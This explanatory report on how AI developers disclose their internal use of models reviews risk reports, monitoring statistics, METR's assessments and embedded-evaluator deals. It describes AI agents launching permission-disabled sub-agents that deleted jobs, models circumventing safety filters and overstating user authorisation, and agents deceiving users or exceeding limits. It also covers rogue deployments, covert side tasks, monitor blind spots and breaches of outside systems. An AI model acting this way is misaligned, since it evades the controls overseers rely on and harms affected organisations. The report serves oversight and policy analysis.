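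Axios describes Model 2 as apparently more powerful than Mythos, Anthropic's strongest line at the time. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's milder description, "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", and its statement that the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. An agency deciding whether to warn ministers would want the company's description, and would want it sooner, since Anthropic's report describes the company a month before publication.

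### Who can use the models

Anthropic's documents reveal more about when staff got access to its models and what went wrong than about how many people had access. The system card for Mythos Preview reports when staff in general got the model and that a 24-hour alignment review came first. A day is long enough to run many automated tests but too short to observe a week of real work, so most of the evidence about how the model behaved in ordinary use must have come later, from monitoring.

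The largest access figure comes from an admission by Anthropic. The company runs classifiers, filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 contractors had access to the models without these filters and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Only the outside vendors had vetted these contractors.

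rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the whole document, adds that the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept. Leaving aside its own testers' work, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

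Delaney and colleagues would ask how many people can use versions with reduced safety filters. For eleven months, Anthropic's honest answer would have been too low by tens of thousands, because the company hadn't noticed that its filters weren't running for contractors. The contractors did not have a helpful-only model, since theirs was presumably still trained to refuse. But a company can only report the access it knows about, so an agency should ask how the company checks that its filters are running.

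Developers publish least about the risks posed by their own staff. Delaney and colleagues modelled many of their recommendations on Anthropic's risk reports, but found that the questions they proposed on insider threats went beyond what the industry currently reports. Anthropic's August report does list ten controls that protect model weights, including a rule that two people must approve any access to them. As in February, Anthropic acknowledged that its security did not extend to sophisticated insiders, and added that no frontier developer's did.

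### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. The 26% figure is for August and comes from a prototype measure called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index is based on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved.

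At AL3, the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person. Anthropic says none of the work it measured has reached AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3 itself.

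News reports quickly left out the definition. At AL4, a person writes the prompt that sets the task, but Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "drives" the work, and Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* described Claude as "directing" it. Both words suggest that Claude chooses what to research.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models then rated the work. A model can rate only what people wrote down, and here it is rating work done by itself or a closely related model. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, a steady bias would distort the 26% figure more than the rise between months, so the rise is better supported. But the rise could also be wrong, because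 employees who use agents more probably also write about them more, and the index would count some of that extra writing as automation.

A share of "work" also depends on how the company weights tasks. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks in a month. Claude leads 26 that would each have taken a person an hour, and the other 74 would each have taken an eight-hour day. Claude then led 26% of the tasks, but only about 4% of the work if tasks are weighted by the hours a person would have needed.

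A person supervises all work at AL4 by definition, but the index doesn't measure how closely that person checks the results. Suppose an engineer supervises two agents in June and reads everything they produce, but by August she supervises twenty and reads only the summaries. All of this work is at AL4, so the index doesn't change, even though she now checks far less of it. The index also wouldn't change if Anthropic improved oversight by giving her two colleagues to share the reading.

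The system card for Mythos Preview gives a different figure. As Charnock and colleagues note, Anthropic reported there that the model made its staff four times as productive on average. Research may not have sped up as much, because more productive staff still have to wait for experiments to run. A project that spends half its time waiting for experiments would become only 1.6 times as fast.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. That is right, and the index is better evidence than a benchmark score because it describes work that people did. An agency can best use the index to decide what to ask. For example, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is a good reason to ask how many agents each person supervises.

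### Thirty thousand agents and fifty cases a week

Anthropic also disclosed in the September post that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent takes it, usually within seconds. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. That is at least 21,000 blocked actions in the month, or nearly 700 a day.

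A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

This is the fullest public account any developer has given of what it monitors and how it responds. An agency would still be missing the number it needs most, which is the share of bad behaviour the monitor catches. The rate at which a monitor blocks actions doesn't show this, because a monitor that missed half of all sabotage could also block one action in 47,000. Measuring that share would require tests with planted sabotage.

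Anthropic's September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is among the best the company has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

The 50 cases are also hard to interpret. The August report and the September post both give about 50 a week, and a round number that stays the same probably reflects how many transcripts the staff can read rather than how many deserve reading. That limit may be sensible if the automated review reliably puts the worst cases first, as Larkfield's software might. An official could test the ranking by asking what staff found in a random sample of the flagged transcripts they would normally never see.

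"Every action" also applies only to the platform that Anthropic measured. The August report described less reassuring coverage across the company as a whole, where after-the-fact monitoring ranged from all of one type of traffic to a tiny sample of others. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, by the end of August the company had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its strongest agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These statements are consistent, but someone who read only the September figure could easily think that Anthropic monitors everything its agents do inside the company.

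The August report describes an incident involving an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor covered with its automated review. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. According to rud.is, the company found these agents because of the damage, not through monitoring. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the sub-agents.

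The system card for Mythos 5.1 reports smaller incidents of the same sort. Monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it also launched sub-agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model was always trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no long-running deception. These findings are useful to planners because they describe a habit of treating barriers as things to get around. The percentage is less useful without the total number of completions, since 0.01% of a million completions is 100 incidents and 0.01% of a billion is 100,000.

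There is less public information about human review of code. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and The Decoder reports that human code review had become the new bottleneck. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, an automated Claude reviewer checks every change before it is merged. Anthropic could therefore truthfully say that it reviews all its code, but an official still wouldn't know what share of training-pipeline changes a human expert reviews. A Claude reviewer may also miss the same mistakes as the Claude model that wrote the code, or share its hidden aims, if it has any.

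The reports also do not make clear which systems an internal model could access. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office listed this among the questions the company had failed to answer fully.

### What stands behind a rating of "low"

The risk reports also rate each danger in words, and these ratings get most of the headlines. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low", mainly because its models had attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests, though it said its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". The caution is welcome, but ratings are hard to compare from one year to the next if they can change while the argument stays the same. An agency also can't tell from the word "low" whether Anthropic means one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

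The reasoning is more informative than the rating. On sabotage by a model, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) begins with two claims, one based on experience with earlier models and the incentives in training, and the other on tests of the model's alignment. Both claim that the model wouldn't be inclined to commit sabotage, which is the kind of argument developers are worst at proving. The report's case also relies on monitoring.

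The February report argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the model had scored close to the maximum on most of the relevant tests. The employees know the work better than any outsider and may well be right, but the sample was small and they were judging a product that their employer wanted to use.

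Seven months later, the Mythos 5.1 card still described that model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Anthropic published the 26% figure just over two weeks afterwards. Both can be true, because a model can do most of the work on many tasks and still lack the judgement that the remaining ones need. A minister who heard only one of these statements would get a very different impression depending on which it was.

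### What OpenAI and others have published

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Anthropic's index measures how much of a company's work AI does, whereas OpenAI's milestone describes what a system can do. A company could reach the milestone and hardly use the system, or score high on the index by using AI only for short tasks, so neither measure can be converted into the other.

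OpenAI has reported that more than half of the tasks lasting four to eight hours that its agents completed successfully still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This figure, which the index lacks, shows that people were often involved, but it leaves out failed tasks, and stepping in could mean anything from fixing a serious error to answering a question. OpenAI has also said that its research team used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for later versions of Codex. An official would especially want to know about this use because an agent was helping to monitor the training of its successor.

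OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sets different rules for internal use at different capability levels. A model at the "High" level must have security controls during development, but needs its other safeguards only before deployment. A model at the "Critical" level needs those safeguards during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. Astra's preliminary "Critical" result therefore mattered for OpenAI's own staff as well as for customers.

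METR's comparison covers twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025. Google DeepMind's framework has thresholds for models that can do machine learning research and for misaligned models, and it suggests safeguards for high-stakes internal use. Meta's covers only cyber, chemical and biological threats, so a model that wasn't unusually dangerous in those fields could take over most of Meta's AI research without crossing a threshold. Meta promises to stop development if it can't reduce a critical risk. xAI's framework covers malicious use and loss of control, but METR does not include it among the eight that set conditions for halting development.

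Frameworks state rules, and a company that omits headcounts from its framework may report them elsewhere. The table therefore leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, because it would be unfair to mark them as silent on how they used their models in 2026. For Anthropic and OpenAI, "silent" means that the publications and press accounts discussed here don't contain an answer.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
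|---|---|---|
| **Access:** how many people, by type of access | Partly: a total for contractors, dates for staff | Partly: "limited" use of one model |
| **Access:** how many can use helpful-only versions | Silent | Silent |
| **Access:** how many staff it has flagged as insider risks | Silent | Silent |
| **Uses:** what the systems do | Answered: research and engineering, with the share that AI leads | Partly: research tasks of up to a few days, debugging training runs |
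| **Uses:** how many agents run at once | Partly: about 30,000 on one platform | Silent |
| **Uses:** how long they work alone | Partly: most of a task from one prompt, without times | Partly: how often people step in on tasks of 4–8 hours |
| **Oversight:** what it monitors and how it responds | Answered for its main platform | Partly: monitoring of Astra's actions and written reasoning |
| **Oversight:** what share of training changes human experts review | Silent | Silent |
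| **Oversight:** what can stop internal use | Partly: a review before wide use, blocking of single actions | Partly: an alignment evaluation, a past pause in staff access |

Both companies say more about what their systems do than about who can use them. This helps readers who want to know how fast AI is advancing, but an agency preparing for theft or misuse most needs the information in the access rows.

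### Why developers withhold detail

Anthropic says it blacked out text in its April risk update on Mythos Preview because some passages would increase the risk of misuse and others would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". In the August report, the company gives another reason for hiding specific weaknesses in its monitoring. It wants to keep them out of search engines and out of training data, where future models could learn about them.

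These are good reasons not to publish a list of weaknesses, but much weaker reasons to keep it from a government. Anthropic lets its technical employees in general, an internal team that tests its arguments, and some outside reviewers read the redacted parts of the April update. A malicious insider is one of the people most able to exploit those passages and may already have them. If Anthropic can accept that risk, it can probably also accept the risk of showing them to a few officials with security clearance, though each extra copy adds some danger because governments also get hacked.

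Developers can also keep more secret than they need to. The August report attaches a redacted caveat to six of the ten controls that protect Anthropic's weights, without saying which six. A reader can't tell whether two-person approval, for example, has a caveat or how serious it is. Anthropic asks everyone who sees the full text of its April update to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. This is a useful check, although the company still decides what to redact.

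Charnock and colleagues discuss the commercial reasons in more detail. A competitor could learn how a company uses AI in its training pipeline, or learn of a large new training run long before release. News that one developer had moved much of its computing to internal research might push others to do the same. The paper recommends publishing summaries, delaying sensitive details, and giving the rest to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. A delay matters little for a public document, but a warning has to arrive in time to act on, so officials should get the details first.

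Companies also fear bad publicity and closer attention from regulators. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can't remove this fear, since the regulator itself may find the practice alarming. A company may understandably keep quiet because of this fear, but that gives a government no reason to accept its silence.

Voluntary disclosure makes this problem worse because companies can avoid bad press by not reporting their failures. When Anthropic reported that its own filters had failed for eleven months, The Next Web put the failure in a headline. Anthropic has urged other developers to publish measurements like its own, but the developers with the worst results have the least reason to do so.

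Anthropic deserves some credit for candour, since a company that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to have reported the contractors or the deleted jobs. Still, thezvi questions whether the worst incidents are on the list, a doubt that applies to any list of incidents a company compiles for itself. The deleted jobs came to light because the damage was obvious, but an agent that did something less noticeable outside the monitored systems might not have made the list.

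Even the simplest figures need careful interpretation. During one week in July, safety work used 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI R&D, and 12% of the computing for research that AI carried out. The company warned that computing is an imperfect measure because safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing many chips. Ghaffary's article for Bloomberg said the same computing went to "safety monitoring", which is a narrower activity. If OpenAI published a figure of 10%, nobody could say which company did more safety work unless both had counted the same things over a typical period.

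Almost all these numbers come from the company they describe. METR has checked parts of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could rerun the index with a different rating model, or read some of the roughly 99,950 transcripts that the monitoring system flags each week but no one at Anthropic sees.

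## What outside assessors found inside the developers

Before Anthropic made those plans, METR had studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were running in-house. The study ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026. The report is closer to what a government would want than a company's own report, because METR chose what to look for and wrote the conclusions itself.

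### How the assessment worked

Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw written reasoning. Each also gave METR confidential information about what its models could do, how employees used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its confidential facts METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

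METR assessed companies rather than single models, and designed the exercise to run periodically rather than at each release. This suits internal deployment well, because the review covers whatever models employees are using at the time. Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview eight days into METR's window, but a model that arrived on 17 March would not have been assessed until the next round.

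### Whether agents could run without permission

METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. If a coding agent started ten copies of itself on the company's chips without anyone knowing, those copies would be a rogue deployment even if they were doing useful work.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active company investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

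METR's conclusion is fairly good news for an emergency planner, since a company that noticed such a problem in March could probably have ended it without outside help. But an investigation starts only when someone suspects something, and the conclusion doesn't show how long a small deployment could have run before then.

METR's evidence on means came from statements from the companies, six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR found that agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies. They could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, as it is when an agent rebuilds an existing program or makes code run faster. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. Their weakness at stealth is reassuring, but Anthropic's September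 results for Mythos 5.1 suggest it may not last.

To assess motive, METR collected incidents from system cards, companies' private accounts and its own tests. It rated how far each agent had knowingly exceeded what the user allowed, and how much the agent had done to conceal this. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

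An agent that is only trying to finish a job might still start a rogue deployment, because more copies could finish it sooner. The Anthropic agent that launched sub-agents with their permission checks turned off seems to have done something like this. Such an agent has little reason to keep its copies running once the job is done. METR's evidence therefore supports concern about small, short-lived deployments much better than it supports the scenario of Stix and colleagues, in which a model hides its aims for months.

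On opportunity, METR thought monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work. The models' architecture prevents them from reasoning silently at length, so on a hard task they have to write down intermediate steps that a monitor can read. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, but that statement does not cover accidents like the one that affected Mythos Preview.

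The companies' monitoring systems had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, though the systems varied in quality. METR staff also spent three weeks testing monitoring at Anthropic and later, with Redwood Research, three weeks testing it at OpenAI. They found new weaknesses at both companies. METR's summaries of the spring assessment don't give the share of each company's agents that the monitors covered or list the outside systems those agents could reach, and an agency would need both to plan a response.

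### What the companies could keep out

The participating companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the release of its confidential information, it could leave without any announcement. Readers therefore can't tell whether any company besides the four in the report began the exercise and dropped out.

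Companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it admits was subjective. It removed some interesting supporting details without saying so. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

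METR says that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced such decisions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. This was probably necessary to get all four to take part, but it helps the worst performer most. If three companies had good monitoring and one had poor monitoring, a report could truthfully say that quality varied without identifying the fourth.

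### What a government could have done with the private reports

An official with all four private reports could have made the comparisons that METR avoided. Suppose one company's monitors covered nearly all of its agents and another's covered only a third. (METR has published no such figures.) The official would know to contact the company with lower coverage first, and could ask the other how it had achieved higher coverage.

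METR could only ask for an explanation, and a company that disliked the question could withdraw. A government could make an answer a condition of a contract, and in Europe it can now legally demand documents if the AI Act covers the model. A government could also combine the reports with intelligence that METR doesn't have, such as a warning that foreign spies were approaching staff at the company with the loosest access controls. And it could ask data centre operators and hospitals to prepare without telling them which company had caused the concern.

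A private report could also have informed governments earlier. METR published its report on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment window closed. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so an official who received a private report on Anthropic in March might have learned about the model before the public did.

However, the companies might have been less open if they had known that officials would read the results, since they let METR in partly because it had no power over them. If each company could choose whether to forward its own private report, officials would probably not see the worst ones. Making more copies of the reports would also give thieves more targets. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

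METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. As of 23 November, its list of updates showed no second report, but the list also omits the first. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR results on 20 November, but these came from tests of public models. METR had warned in May that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months, so an official who relied on the spring conclusion in December would be assuming that this hadn't happened.

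### What government testers can reach

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI rely on developers' cooperation too. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after public release. These agreements are voluntary, and neither institute can compel a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

Asked about pre-release testing in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and with private testers such as METR and Apollo Research, and gave its o3 model as an example. Such tests can take place while employees are already using the model inside the company, but they don't cover how employees use it.

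An agreement tied to release works badly for a model the company never intends to release. Anthropic has no plan to sell Model 2, so there may be no launch date to prompt a test. The company could still voluntarily offer the model to officials, as it did with Mythos Preview, but the institutes would then depend on the company's decision for access to the models outsiders know least about.

Testing also becomes harder as it gets closer to real internal use. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that moving from one model to a larger system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation to the result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results were meaningful outside the test settings. A government that tests one copy of a model may therefore learn little about 30,000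 agents working on a company's own code.

Keeping test questions secret from the developer is a technical problem that may be easier to solve. A government testing for cyberattack skills may not want the developer to see its questions, because they could reveal what the government knows, and the developer could train on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a new organisation that works on auditing, in which Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts. Three Google DeepMind researchers suggested that this protection would matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. Hiding the prompts doesn't reveal anything new about how Google uses its models.

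### The promises of September

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators inside the company the kind of access an employee has. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. The proposal went well beyond testing models before release, since embedded evaluators could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company uses its models day to day.

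On 29 September, President Trump presented a White House accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to NPR, the companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

The accord is voluntary, and NPR's description doesn't name any public body that would receive an auditor's findings. If the findings go only to the company, officials will learn only what it chooses to tell them. The words "auditor or evaluator" could also cover anything from a short review of a company's policies to a permanent team in its offices. Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028, but until then the companies have considerable freedom to decide what counts.

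The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had supported "editorial independence". But, citing two people familiar with the talks, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams work and preventing anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

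Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it was seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. The companies' worry about secrets is reasonable, because someone who has seen two developers' training methods would be valuable to a third. But limiting each evaluator to one company would make it harder to notice that a practice one developer calls normal has already caused trouble at another.

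### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted information.

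Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

With this access, evaluators could probably check most of a return like Larkfield's. They could compare its figures with the company's records and ask an engineer how carefully she had read the last 50 changes she approved, or what would stop working if someone shut the model down. The agreement doesn't require METR to answer those questions.

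Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, much as nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at power plants. It concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for a public authority that can order changes. METR can publish its findings, and a critical report might well embarrass Anthropic into acting, but no official has to receive or respond to the report.

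Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access later.

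Payment is another difficulty. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

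METR also depends on companies, though less so. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and refuses payment for its assessments, but that companies have given it free access to models that it also uses for research and engineering. A government would have its own conflicts of interest, particularly if its defence ministry relied on the same models, but it could pay its examiners without needing the developer's goodwill.

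### What METR learned about Anthropic's research

METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in a project that Anthropic says is separate from the embedded evaluators' work. METR examined internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

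METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in The Indian Express, reports that since October 2025 their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen at an estimated 1.9 times the previous rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. People still controlled the research and used the models mainly as assistants.

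The benchmark result is the best public evidence so far that AI is speeding up research inside a developer. But it covers only one company, and NDTV reports that it concerns "well specified tasks". A model may improve quickly at those tasks but more slowly at judging which experiment to run.

The employees' own estimates are weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5. METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, partly because people are poorly calibrated on such questions. Research as a whole would also speed up by much less, since staff still have to wait for experiments.

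METR's assessment also identified three unreleased models by codename. Anthropic had finished the training runs for Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Its August risk report disclosed Model 2, but Models 3 and 4 came later. A preparedness agency would have wanted to know about each training run when it finished.

METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers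 go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team had some disagreements. Evidence this ambiguous especially needs review by a second group of experts, and CAISI or the AI Security Institute could do this in confidence.

METR also reviewed the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, and finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A law that required notice only when the company decided that a model had crossed such a threshold could therefore leave officials waiting while experts disagreed. Requiring notice when employees start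 using the model would avoid this.

In May, METR had judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because its argument neglected the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The November findings appear to support that criticism, since people were still in charge when the rate of improvement doubled.

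### OpenAI's shorter and narrower agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The engagements are short pilots, the assessors can't read Slack, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety policies.

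Apollo's work comes closest to internal deployment. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI testing four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards
- strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt

To check the third claim, Apollo needs records of real internal use, and OpenAI has agreed to provide monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. If Apollo sees only what the monitors flagged, it could confirm that OpenAI had interpreted those cases honestly but could easily miss an attempt that no monitor caught. A random sample of ordinary sessions would help Apollo find such attempts.

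METR's first assignment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but cannot publish results about models that remain internal. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

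| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | What the company can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four developers, February to March | Strongest internal models, raw reasoning, information on use and monitoring | Any non-public information; it could also withdraw silently |
| METR on research speed at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data and staff interviews | Any non-public information, though METR can report that it is missing |
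| METR team at Anthropic, announced in October | Roughly what internal risk teams see, with three exclusions | Narrow categories of information |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

Outside access has improved since the spring, though not everywhere. As late as October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms on METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions.

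Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that assessors are ready to audit anything yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that developers don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Apollo's four claims partly answer her first point. Her second is harder to answer because even careful tests may fail to predict what a stronger model will do.

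But an agency can get much of what it needs without waiting for that science. Even without a theory of scheming, an assessor can count the people who can copy a model's weights, list the systems its agents can reach, or time a shutdown drill. OpenAI's agreements concentrate on the harder scientific questions, but a preparedness agency would want someone to collect these simpler facts too.

Assessors also need employees who feel free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

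Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, information from a conversation with an employee can appear in Apollo's reports only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions. If an engineer said that her team switches off a monitor on busy nights, but Apollo couldn't confirm this from the logs and OpenAI declined to attest to it, the public would learn only that Apollo couldn't confirm something. A government would learn no more unless it could speak to the engineer itself.

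## What the incidents of 2026 showed about late disclosure

During 2026, AI agents from several developers got into other organisations' computer systems, usually while the developers were testing the agents. For each incident, a government would want to know when it happened, when the developer discovered it, when a government was first notified, and when it was made public. Only one incident has firm dates for all four.

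| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to a government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from the victim | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | 24 July | Unknown | 30 July |
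| Google model at three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | By late September |
| OpenAI's pause of a long-horizon model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 20 July |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time, and it was still 18 June in California when that breach happened.

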